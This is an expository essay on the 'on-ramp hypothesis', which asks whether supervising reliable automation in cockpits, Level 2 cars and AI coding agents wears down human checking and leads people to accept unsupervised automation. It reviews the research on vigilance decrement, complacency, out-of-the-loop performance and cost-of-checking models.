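# Habituation from supervised to unsupervised automation in driving and aviation

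## Supervised and unsupervised automation, and the argument to be tested

Supervised automation does a task while a person watches it, ready to step in at any moment. Aircraft autopilots and the driver-assistance systems in many new cars work this way. Unsupervised automation does the task without requiring anyone to watch it in real time, as in a taxi with an empty driver's seat. When a supervised machine hardly ever fails, the supervisor has nothing to do most of the time but is still needed for the rare moments when it fails.

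According to the on-ramp hypothesis, people who supervise automation come to trust it more than is warranted, and that trust makes them readier to accept automation that nobody supervises. Some would extend the claim to artificial intelligence and predict that people who now check the work of AI assistants will, for the same reasons, eventually let the assistants work unchecked.

### What an autopilot leaves to the pilot

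An autopilot holds targets that a pilot has chosen. *Automated Flight Control*, a handbook chapter from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives the example of a turn to a heading of 270 degrees, or due west. The pilot turns a knob to 270 and engages the heading mode. The flight director, the computing part of the system, uses the aircraft's present heading and bank angle to determine which way to turn and selects a bank of usually 30 degrees or less. Servos then move the control surfaces. Once the aircraft reaches the heading, it stays there, in the chapter's words, "until fuel starvation".

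That phrase describes the machine's limits fairly well. In heading mode, the autopilot does not follow any route programmed into the navigation computer. If the pilot sets a faster climb than the engines can sustain, the aircraft "will fly itself into a stall". So the pilot has to set sensible targets, read the display to confirm which mode is active, check that the aircraft is on the intended track, and stay ready to fly by hand.

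Airlines divide this work between two pilots. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), a guidance document for airlines, describes the pilot flying as "always controlling the airplane whether autoflight systems are on or off". The other pilot should be ready and able to intervene. In the US, the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires an airline pilot who is at the controls but not flying to monitor.

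### What a Level 2 car leaves to the driver

Engineers call a driving system Level 2 if it steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. The best-known example is Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, which changes lanes, follows a navigation route, stops at intersections and makes left and right turns, on city streets as well as highways. An aircraft autopilot carries out a manoeuvre the pilot has already decided on, whereas the Tesla system selects the manoeuvre and the driver has to notice when the choice is bad.

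Tesla tells owners that they are responsible for the speed and control of the car at all times, and warns them, "Do not become complacent." Researchers use "complacency" to mean checking automation less than its real failure rate and the stakes call for. Some owners now use Full Self-Driving on 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but they remain responsible on every trip. In Europe, Tesla renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

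Pilots and drivers also have very different amounts of time to respond when automation fails. Under the FAA's (2014) guidance on certifying autopilots, test pilots wait three seconds after recognising a failure in cruise before they begin to recover, and one second on approach to landing. A car at 70 miles an hour covers about 94 metres in three seconds, and its wheels are perhaps a metre from the edge of the lane. Airline pilots also have a colleague and a training department, while drivers are often alone and start by reading through user agreements on a touchscreen. Findings from cockpits may still hold in cars, but these differences mean that can't be assumed.

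### The driving levels

The levels come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from an engineering association. The level depends on who does each of three jobs: steering and controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, and taking over when something breaks or the car reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for.

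| Level | What the system does | What the person must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Do the rest and supervise | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road, supervise, take over at once if needed | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
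| 3 | Does all the driving within set conditions | Take over when the system asks | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot |
| 4 | Does all the driving within set conditions, and stops safely without help | Nothing; the person is a passenger | Waymo's driverless taxis |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human driver could | Nothing; the person is a passenger | None on sale |

The line between supervised and unsupervised automation falls between Levels 2 and 3. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, labels Levels 0, 1 and 2 "You Drive, You Monitor", however much of the steering the car does. Level 3 counts as unsupervised because nobody has to watch the road, but the person behind the wheel must still be able to respond to a request for a takeover, in which a human resumes control.

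Carmakers are also pulling back from Level 3. Mercedes-Benz brought the first Level 3 cars to US consumers in late 2023, according to Kittelson's *Level 3 Automation Is Here*. Mercedes and BMW are now both leaving Level 3 for the time being, according to Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW does not offer its system on the facelifted 7 Series and cites weak demand, though development continues. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), cites an analyst firm's explanation that the systems work in few conditions, cost a lot and see little use. The manufacturer also takes on part of the responsibility for the driving, which brings more legal risk and more expensive testing.

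An important rule for the on-ramp hypothesis is that the SAE International standard assigns levels by the role the design gives each party, regardless of what the person does. A driver who neglects the road "still has the role of driver", so a Level 2 car with an inattentive driver is still supervised automation, though badly supervised, and does not become a Level 4 car. The driver's neglect does not mean that anyone has decided the car can do without a driver.

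### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The hypothesis requires distinguishing several concepts that people often confuse in everyday talk. Trust is the attitude of expecting the automation to do the task well. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goal" under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition is widely used, and *The More You Know* (Kraus, 2019) applies it to automated cars.

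Reliance is the behavior of leaving the system on, not checking it and not stepping in. For simplicity, Lee and See treat it as a choice between engaging and disengaging the automation, but they note that in practice it is often a matter of degree. They use "misuse" for relying on automation inappropriately and "disuse" for rejecting help it could have given.

A driver's trust in automation can differ from their reliance on it. Suppose two people drive the same Level 2 car along the same motorway. One thinks the system is poor and expects it to handle the next merge badly, but she looks at her phone because a message has come in and the last forty minutes have been dull. The other thinks the system drives better than he does, but he watches the road out of habit and because his children are in the back. A researcher who judged trust from camera footage of their faces would conclude that she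 trusts the system more, because the camera records reliance. A questionnaire, which records trust, would show that he does.

Trust influences reliance, and the two are probably more closely related in most people than in this pair. But boredom, workload, habit and fear of a fine also affect reliance, so a finding that drivers look away more after a month with a system is not enough to show that they trust it more.

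Acceptance, as distinct from trust and reliance, is the willingness to use, ride in, buy or permit a particular kind of automation. A person can accept one kind and reject another. The man with the children might be glad of his Level 2 car but refuse to put them in a driverless taxi. The woman with the phone might happily take the taxi because she thinks a company that removes the steering wheel has at least taken responsibility for the result. Acceptance also involves more people than trust and reliance do, because voters and regulators can permit or forbid a machine they have never ridden in.

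### The hypothesis as five premises

The on-ramp hypothesis depends on five claims, each of which could turn out to be false, although it sounds like common sense when stated in one sentence.

1. People who supervise reliable automation watch it less over time. The time meant here is weeks and months. Attention also fades within a single stretch of watching, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, but a lapse that mends itself by the next morning leads nowhere in particular. Evidence against the premise would be watching that holds steady through months of use, whether researchers measure it by glances at the road or by checks of the instruments. A decline would not help the premise either if people who drive the same roads without automation show an equal one.

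2. Their trust comes to exceed what their experience warrants. Growing trust is not enough to show this. A driver who is frightened of the system in the first week and relaxed by the tenth may simply have learned what it can do, and the match between trust and real ability has its own name, calibration. The premise says that people end up expecting more than their record of use can support, for instance that a car which has coped with dry motorways will cope with snow. It would be in trouble if experienced users could name the situations in which their system fails, lowered their trust after its errors, and settled at a level that its record justifies.

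3. That trust carries over to acceptance of unsupervised automation. People who like new technology buy driver assistance and may also welcome driverless taxis, so a survey taken on a single day could find the two together even if neither had any effect on the other. A proper test follows the same people before and after they use a supervised system, and compares them with similar people who never had one. If acceptance stayed flat or fell over those months, the premise would fail. That outcome is easy to imagine. Anyone who has corrected a car's mistakes for half a year has had a close view of the reasons for not riding in one without a driver.

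4. Acceptance helps bring about the supervisor's removal. Drivers and passengers do not decide on their own whether a vehicle needs a supervisor. Manufacturers, regulators and insurers have a say, and they have costs, liability and accident records to think about. The premise asks only that people's willingness makes removal likelier or earlier. Two sorts of history would speak against it: supervisors who stay for decades although the public is content with the automation, and supervisors who disappear while most of the public still objects. BMW's decision on the 7 Series shows that demand can matter, since the company cites too little of it. It does not show that the missing ingredient was trust. Buyers may have trusted the system well enough and found it too expensive for the few roads on which it worked.

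5. AI assistants are alike in the relevant respects. Take a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software on a user's instructions. Its user, like a driver at Level 2, oversees work that is mostly right and has to catch the part that is not. The user often has more time, however, and can test the code afterwards or undo a change, which a driver cannot do with a collision. Another difference points the other way. In some tools the user can switch off the requests for approval, so the supervisor's removal needs no regulator and no new vehicle, only a change of settings by the supervisor. The premise would lose support if experienced users went on checking as much as beginners, or if they relaxed only on tasks where a mistake is cheap to reverse.

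The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If supervisors watch less but the other premises are false, today's cars and cockpits have a safety problem, but we learn little about whether people will accept future ones. If people never trust the automation more than their experience justifies but the other premises hold, supervised use still leads them to accept unsupervised automation. In that case, though, they have learned from use that the automation is good, and have good reason to stop insisting on a supervisor. The hypothesis is a warning only because it includes the word "unwarranted", which the second premise has to justify.

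The first premise may help explain the second, which would give the hypothesis a mechanism as well as a sequence. Someone who looks away misses the small errors that would have lowered their trust, such as a late brake or a drift towards the kerb, and so remembers a better record than the car has. If this is right, then among people who use the same system for the same distance, those who watch least should overrate it most.

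## Why attention fades when people watch for rare events

People get worse at noticing rare events as the minutes pass, even when they keep their eyes on a display. Psychologists began to study this effect, called the vigilance decrement, because of a failure in the Second World War. British aircrews on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the blips that marked German submarines. Although the observers were well trained and had good reason to care, they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from National Academies Press. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

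### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth, who published his results in 1948, wanted to know how long a radar operator's shift should be. He replaced the radar with a simpler device, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand of a clock, one step every second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, about once in every hundred movements, and the participant had to report each skip. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break.

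Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two hours. Researchers have since found the same pattern in many other tasks. According to the National Academies Press chapter, the decline ends 20 to 35 minutes into the watch, and at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. If the task is very demanding, the decline can begin within the first few minutes.

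The people who took a break recovered completely. Mackworth also tried two variations on the two-hour watch. In one, participants had to listen for a telephone while they watched the clock. Waiting for the call made their performance worse overall. The call came after an hour, with a message urging them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply. In the other variation, a second board showed an aircraft entering a supposed danger zone, where Mackworth had told participants to expect more signals. This made no difference.

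### Failing to see a signal and declining to report it

A falling detection rate can mean two things. The watcher may have become worse at telling a signal from the background, or may see as well as before but want to be surer before reporting anything. To separate the two, researchers also count false alarms, the times when a watcher reports a signal that was not there. Signal detection theory turns the two rates into two measures:

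d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of signals that the watcher reports, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless events that the watcher reports as signals. The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Sensitivity, d', rises as the watcher gets better at telling signals from everything else, and the criterion, c, rises as the watcher becomes less willing to report.

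A hypothetical watcher starts with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. An hour later, her hit rate has fallen to 75%. To explain the drop, we also need to know her false alarm rate at that point.

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 90% | 5% | 2.9 | 0.2 |
| An hour later, if false alarms fall | 75% | 2% | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| An hour later, if false alarms rise | 75% | 15% | 1.7 | 0.2 |

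Suppose an observer used to detect 90% of signals and now detects 75%. If her false alarm rate has fallen to 2%, she has mainly become less willing to report signals, and her ability to tell signals from non-signals has hardly changed. Her reduced willingness alone would have lowered her detection rate to 78%, which accounts for 12 of the 15 points she lost. If her false alarm rate has instead risen to 15%, she is as willing to report as before but has become worse at telling signals from non-signals.

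Over time, people watching for rare events mostly miss more signals because they become more cautious about reporting them. False alarms usually decline along with hits, and the National Academies Press chapter reports that the decline in detection often involves this caution without a loss of sensitivity, the ability to tell signals from other events. Sensitivity does fall in very demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly, or the watcher has to compare each event with one held in memory.

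Growing more cautious about reporting signals can even be sensible. If the invented watcher regards a miss and a false alarm as equally bad and wants to make as few errors as possible, her best criterion is c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d', where p is the share of events that are signals. With one signal in a hundred, as on Mackworth's clock, and a d' of 2.9, that criterion is about 1.6. She would then report only 46% of the signals but make far fewer errors in total than she did at the start, because harmless events are so common. A driver can't treat the two errors as equally bad, since braking for nothing usually does much less harm than hitting a stopped lorry, and neither can someone who reviews an AI agent's commands for the rare destructive one.

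### Why detection falls

Psychologists disagree about why attention fades. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* describes the debate as open but identifies depletion as the predominant view. On this view, attention draws on limited mental resources, and continuous watching uses them up faster than they can recover. Underload theorists argue instead that watching is so dull that people stop engaging with it and their minds wander. A third explanation is that people learn during the watch how rarely signals appear, so they come to expect and report fewer of them.

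Depletion explains why watching is tiring. In research covered by the National Academies Press chapter, people rated vigilance tasks as more mentally demanding than mental arithmetic, and their reported fatigue rose by 120 percent in one 40-minute session. Stress hormone levels also rose. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories, which blamed falling arousal, did not explain this well, but it credits later mind-wandering theories with solving the problem.

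The rate of harmless events is better evidence because it bears on all three explanations. When these events come faster, people detect fewer signals and their performance usually declines more steeply, even when experimenters keep the proportion of signals the same. A busier display should be less boring, and each event is still just as likely to be a signal, so neither underload nor rarity easily explains the result. Depletion does, because inspecting each event takes some effort.

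Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, tested depletion by interrupting a watching task. Their 266 students watched a small oval flash on a screen every 1.2 seconds and pressed a key when it appeared 25 millimetres from the centre instead of 20. After nearly two minutes, one group rested for 1.76 minutes with a countdown on the screen, another switched to watching for a letter O among Ds and backward Ds, and a third carried on with the ovals. Then everyone did the oval task again. Sensitivity, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.915 to 0.931 in the group that rested. It fell from 0.910 to 0.886 in the group that switched to letters and from 0.908 to 0.883 in the group that had no break.

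If boredom were the whole problem, changing tasks should have helped the letter group. Their sensitivity did not improve, although they slowed down less than the students who stayed with the ovals. In a second experiment with 521 students, those who rested again did best and those who worked continuously did worst. However, the differences were small, and almost one oval in five was a target, so the targets were not really rare.

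Other results are hard to explain by depletion. Adams and his colleagues had people monitor displays with between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours, and found little or no decline in performance, although participants missed many signals throughout. If effort depletes attention, these tasks should have depleted it quickly. Mackworth's telephone call also counts against depletion, because a few words of encouragement can't restore depleted attention. His participants must have had some attention left that they were not using.

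The rarity of signals explains well why people become more cautious about reporting them. It also explains why people who first practise with frequent signals go on to detect more than people who first practise with rare ones, whatever the later rate, since expectations formed in one session can carry over to later ones.

Probably no single explanation covers every task. Depletion seems to best explain why people become less able to detect signals that are hard to pick out, while rarity seems to best explain why they become more reluctant to report signals that are obvious. Supervising a car involves some of both. A stopped lorry is easy to see, but it is much harder to judge whether the car will brake for it, and the car usually does.

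### Drivers watching for hazards

Laboratory vigilance tasks use displays such as clocks and ovals, which are very different from traffic, so Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested for the vigilance decrement in a driving simulator in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*. Participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched the road for hazards that the automation might not handle. Their detection rate "declined precipitously" and their reactions slowed as the drive went on. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, much as people do in the laboratory tasks.

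Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a follow-up study in which the researchers put 60 licensed drivers in a simulated automated car and told them they would not need the steering wheel, brake or accelerator. The hazards were vehicles stopped dangerously at intersections or intruding into the driver's lane. Electronics360 reported that the drivers' accuracy in detecting these hazards fell by between 7% and 21% over a 40-minute drive.

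These are substantial losses for a drive shorter than many commutes, but they are hard to apply to a real Level 2 car. Real losses could be larger, because detection tends to get worse as signals get rarer, and an experimenter who wants to measure a decline within 40 minutes has to show people far more hazards than a good system would miss in that time. They could also be smaller, because drivers may try harder when a crash could kill them or their family. People driving by hand also tire, so the automation may not have caused all of the decline.

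### Pilots' wandering thoughts

An airline cockpit is a better place to study experienced supervisors. In *Thoughts in flight*, Casner and Schooler (2014) had 18 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator on an approach route into New York's John F. Kennedy airport that required them to pass certain points at set altitudes. Pilots could let the computer plan and fly the descent, or work out when to descend and enter each altitude themselves as they went. Every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the task at hand, something else to do with the flight, or something unrelated, such as dinner.

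More automation freed the pilots to think ahead. When the computer planned the descent, 56% of their answers concerned wider matters of the flight, against 29% when they planned it themselves. Unrelated thoughts were about equally common at both levels of automation, at 18% and 21%, and varied more with how well the flight was going. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when they were on course to meet the altitude and speed requirements, but 7% when they were missing them. The figure was 25% when nobody was operating the automation's controls and 2% when someone was. The pilots chose their own level of automation, and only 24 of the 144 answers came from the lower one, so the comparison between levels is weaker than the other two.

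Pilots whose minds wander may still notice everything they need to, so in *Vigilance impossible* (2015) Casner and Schooler also measured how well pilots monitored. They tested the altitude callout, which the pilot who is not flying must make as the aircraft climbs or descends to an assigned altitude. Airlines had introduced it after the crew of a 1972 flight became absorbed in a faulty indicator light and let their aircraft descend into the Everglades. Sixteen 747 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, did the task in a simulator with an experimenter sitting behind them. They missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25%.

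The pilots' success rate was about the same on the first, second and third callouts of flight segments that lasted 16.5 minutes on average. Casner and Schooler argue that a decline should have begun to show by then, since most of the decline in laboratory studies happens in the first 15 minutes. But with only about 47 callouts at each point, chance alone moves the success rate by about six percentage points. A fall of ten points, similar to Mackworth's, could easily have gone unnoticed.

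Interruptions had a much more visible effect on performance. Pilots made 82% of callouts when they had nothing else to do, but only 42% when they were talking or operating equipment. When the experimenter asked what they were thinking about, their thoughts were off the flight 36% of the time. Their minds wandered from the start of a segment, rather than increasingly as it went on. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely they will be needed, so they don't have to learn it during the watch.

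Pilots had some control over when their minds wandered. During approaches, air traffic control left gaps between instructions, and 32 of the pilots' 38 off-task thoughts came in those gaps. Mind wandering in this phase was not associated with missed callouts. The arrival phase had few such gaps, but pilots' minds still wandered. In that phase, they had made 91% of callouts when they next reported being on task, compared with 68% when they next reported being off task.

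The monitoring pilot's thoughts wandered only slightly more often when the other pilot used the highest level of automation (37% of probes) than when the other pilot flew by hand (33%). The pilot's role made more difference. With the highest level of automation running, pilots reported off-task thoughts 21% of the time when they were the pilot flying and 41% when they were monitoring, although both jobs then consisted largely of watching the automation. Casner and Schooler suspect that the monitoring role makes a pilot feel less involved in the flight, which has little to do with how reliable the machine is.

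### A decline that mends with rest

The vigilance decrement supports the on-ramp hypothesis less than one might expect. The hypothesis depends on habituation that lasts from one drive to the next. Habituation here means a weakening of checking or alarm after repeated exposure without consequence. The vigilance decrement can disappear after a short rest. Mackworth's participants, who had no automation to trust, got worse at noticing a pointer's skips because they had been watching it for half an hour, and after half an hour away from it they were as good as before. Helton and Russell's students recovered in less than two minutes.

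The rarity of signals may still connect the fading of attention within a drive to habituation over months. A depleted driver recovers overnight, but she still remembers that the car almost never makes a mistake. She may then start her next drive with her mind already elsewhere, as Casner and Schooler's pilots started their flights. Her expectation is close to trust, and it may be accurate. To find out whether it builds up, researchers have to follow drivers for weeks or months and compare their attention in the first ten minutes of a drive in the first week and in the tenth.

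## Complacency: checking reliable automation less

A supervisor can miss a failure because she is busy with other tasks and isn't watching the automation, which has worked without trouble so far. This is complacency if she should have been checking more. It differs from the vigilance decrement, which affects people who are watching.

Complacency used to mean more than checking reliable automation less. A 1970s NASA manual for classifying aviation incident reports described it as self-satisfaction based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". That description combines a mood, a belief and a lapse. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) still considered the term poorly defined. Experimenters can't observe self-satisfaction, though they can count checks and missed failures.

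Two other problems can look like complacency. A junior pilot may notice that the aircraft is drifting off course and keep quiet because he assumes the computer knows better. He isn't complacent, because he has checked, but he lacks confidence in himself. The second problem, automation bias, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, or to do nothing because the machine gave no warning. A doctor who accepts a computer's mistaken diagnosis shows automation bias even if she looked at the screen carefully. The boundary between complacency and automation bias is blurred, because a person who doesn't check is also likely to follow bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, treats the two as overlapping, with attention central to both.

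### The flight-simulation experiments

Parasuraman and his colleagues gave 24 adults three jobs to do at once on a computer. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, kept two fuel tanks at the right level by switching pumps on and off, and supervised software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer on one gauge moved away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, lit a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the right key.

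Some participants used software of constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for half of them and 9 of the 16 for the other half. The remaining participants used software that alternated between catching 14 and 9 faults from block to block. On average, both groups therefore had to catch the same number of faults that the software missed, about four and a half per block. The experimenters told all participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, but also said that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

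In the first ten minutes, the two conditions did not differ significantly. In every later block, people with variable software caught significantly more of the failures. They were catching over 80% after the fourth block, while detection stayed low among people with constant software. Catching more failures did not make their flying worse, since joystick and fuel performance were no different. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes of the two-hour experiment. People who had worked with constant software then improved, but still caught fewer failures than those who had worked with variable software.

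Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave a fuller account based on two experiments with 40 people. The difference in failure detection between people using software of constant reliability and people using software of variable reliability appeared after about 20 minutes. When supervising the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

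That last result is the best reason to separate complacency from the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants got worse at watching one dull thing. Here, people with one thing to watch did well, but they did poorly when other work competed for their attention. The gap also lasted through four separate half-hour sessions, so breaks did not remove it as they remove the vigilance decrement. This is a first sign of a habit that carries over from one period of supervision to the next, as the on-ramp hypothesis requires, although the evidence comes from two hours in a laboratory rather than months in a car.

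Performance in the experiment depended on whether the software's reliability stayed constant, so the experiment doesn't quite show that people check reliable automation less, although it is often cited as proof. Among people with constant software, those whose software missed two faults in a block did no better or worse than those whose software missed seven, a result Parasuraman and colleagues called somewhat surprising. With only 24 people split among the versions, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. Their explanation was that people form a view of a machine early and stop revising it if the machine keeps behaving the same way, but keep revising it if the machine's behavior changes.

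Even the better software missed one fault in eight, which would be intolerable in an aircraft. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested people in a session with only one failure, and many missed it when they had other tasks to do. In *Near-Perfect Automation* (2021), Sibley, Devlin and colleagues had 73 people supervise three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, overlooking one target and raising one false alarm. Only 34% of the participants caught the overlooked target, while 67% caught the false alarm.

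The difference makes sense because a false alarm is easy to notice, while a missed target leaves the screen looking normal. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 participants likewise overlooked the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A supervisor who checks only when something looks odd will therefore catch the obvious failures but few of the others.

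Sibley and colleagues also asked people how much they trusted the system. Trust fell among those who noticed the failures and rose among those who did not, because as far as they knew, the system had been perfect. This bears on the second premise of the on-ramp hypothesis, that trust comes to exceed what experience warrants. The system was nearly perfect, so the people who missed its failures were not badly wrong, but the same process would also raise trust in a much less reliable system.

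According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. This is a narrower claim than the one they make about automation bias, which they say neither training nor instructions can prevent. Practice with reliable automation consists mostly of seeing it work, so it is not surprising that more practice doesn't help with complacency.

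### Bainbridge's ironies and the operator out of the loop

A decade before these experiments, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation gives people a job they can't do. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) was mainly about chemical plants and other process industries. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, leaving operators with the tasks they can't automate and the job of monitoring the rest. Operators must then check that the computer is doing the job properly, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than they do.

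She saw no easy solution. If operators can't watch for rare faults, the plant needs an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and the operator won't do that either if the alarm has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers can require the operator to log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A computer may also make decisions too fast, and from too many variables, for anyone to check them as they happen, so the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to contain.

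Taking over is even harder, because manual skills fade and operators lose their sense of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge mentions that operators who ran plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer in an emergency has no time to do this. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need a person least often, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

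Bainbridge ran no experiment to test these arguments, and she overstated one of her premises. She cites Mackworth for the claim that nobody can keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, and calls monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible". But the accuracy of Mackworth's watchers fell only modestly. Her point about who checks the alarm doesn't depend on the overstated premise, and it has held up better.

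She also considered making failures more common on purpose to keep operators alert, but rejected the idea because they would stop trusting the system. In the flight simulations, people kept watching software whose reliability varied, presumably because they could not come to rely on it. This suggests a dilemma, since no carmaker wants to sell a system with varying reliability.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a rereading of Bainbridge's paper, applies her argument to her own profession. Human factors specialists tend to treat variability in human performance as a problem to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without it. Systems have operators so that someone can improvise when the procedure doesn't cover the situation.

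The engineer Mica Endsley gave the takeover problem its usual name, the out-of-the-loop problem. In her account, a person needs situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. Doing a task keeps this awareness up to date, but people who watch a machine do it tend to fall behind, and when it fails they have to catch up before they can act. This could happen even to a supervisor who checks as often as she should, because watching decisions keeps a person less aware than making them. Being out of the loop is therefore a different problem from complacency, and more checking may not fix it.

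In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber tested different ways of dividing work between people and a machine. People performed best in normal conditions when the machine carried out the actions, but this arrangement also hurt their recovery when the machine failed. When the machine chose among the options, people reported less workload and had better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. Automating decisions therefore doesn't always reduce people's awareness, which complicates any simple rule about how much to automate.

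### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers believe that the more a machine does, the better things go while it works and the worse they go when it stops. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is low for a machine that only gathers information, higher for one that also interprets it, and highest for one that chooses an action and carries it out.

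The evidence comes mainly from a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, the analysts ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked the results, and computed Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
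| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Each of these averages differed significantly from zero, although the one for situation awareness only just did (p = 0.049). Five of the nine experiments on breakdowns found worse recovery with more automation. The analysts counted any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, which was sensible given how little the original papers reported. As a result, tau measures how consistently recovery got worse, but not how much worse it got.

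The trade-off looked far stronger in the six experiments that compared machines that only informed people with machines that chose for them. The correlation with performance in these experiments was +0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it broke down. If that holds generally, it is worrying for Level 2 cars, since a system such as Tesla's chooses manoeuvres as well as carrying them out. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both, so the −0.90 should carry very little weight until others have repeated it.

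All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants, so critics have asked whether the rule holds for professionals doing complicated work. Jamieson and Skraaning tested it with expert operators in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant and reported no trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). Wickens and his colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning later argued that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and that designers should not expect to deduce from general laws how people will perform in them. Neither side has formally reanalysed the 18 experiments to settle the matter. The lumberjack effect seems a reasonable expectation for people with little experience doing fairly simple tasks, a description that fits most drivers better than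 reactor operators.

### When checking less makes sense

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a more basic objection in *Attention and Complacency* (2000). Checking takes time and attention that a supervisor could spend on something else, so it is sensible to check a reliable machine less than an unreliable one. Even a supervisor who checks as often as she should will miss some failures that happen between checks, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers have to work out how often the supervisor should have checked and show that she checked less often.

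A simple version of the calculation uses three quantities. Let p be the probability that the automation has failed when the supervisor could check, L the loss that a check would prevent if it had, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

p × L > c

Suppose c = 1 and L = 1,000. If the automation fails once in a hundred times, p = 0.01 and a check prevents an expected loss of 10, which is more than c, so the supervisor should check. If it fails once in ten thousand times, p = 0.0001 and a check prevents an expected loss of 0.1, which is less than c, so she should spend her time on something else. The break-even point is p = c / L, or one failure in a thousand. If a check catches only half of the failures, the break-even point doubles to one in five hundred, so people who are bad at spotting failures have less reason to look for them.

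A large enough potential loss can make checking worthwhile even when failures are rare. With L = 1,000,000, a check is worth 100 times its cost even at p = 0.0001. In driving, one glance covers only a few seconds of road, so the supervisor has to watch more or less continuously. Suppose a car needs the driver to intervene once every 10,000 miles. At 70 miles an hour, that is about 143 hours of watching, and if the driver values her attention at $10 an hour, the watching costs about $1,430 per failure. A crash with injuries costs far more, so she should watch. If the car needs her only once in 10 million miles, the cost rises to $1.43 million per failure, and whether she should watch depends on how many of those failures would kill someone.

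This limits what the first premise of the on-ramp hypothesis can show. If people watch a car less after six months, they may be complacent, or the car may be reliable enough to need less watching. The flight-simulation results are open to the same doubt, because participants were told to concentrate on other work and missing a fault had no consequences.

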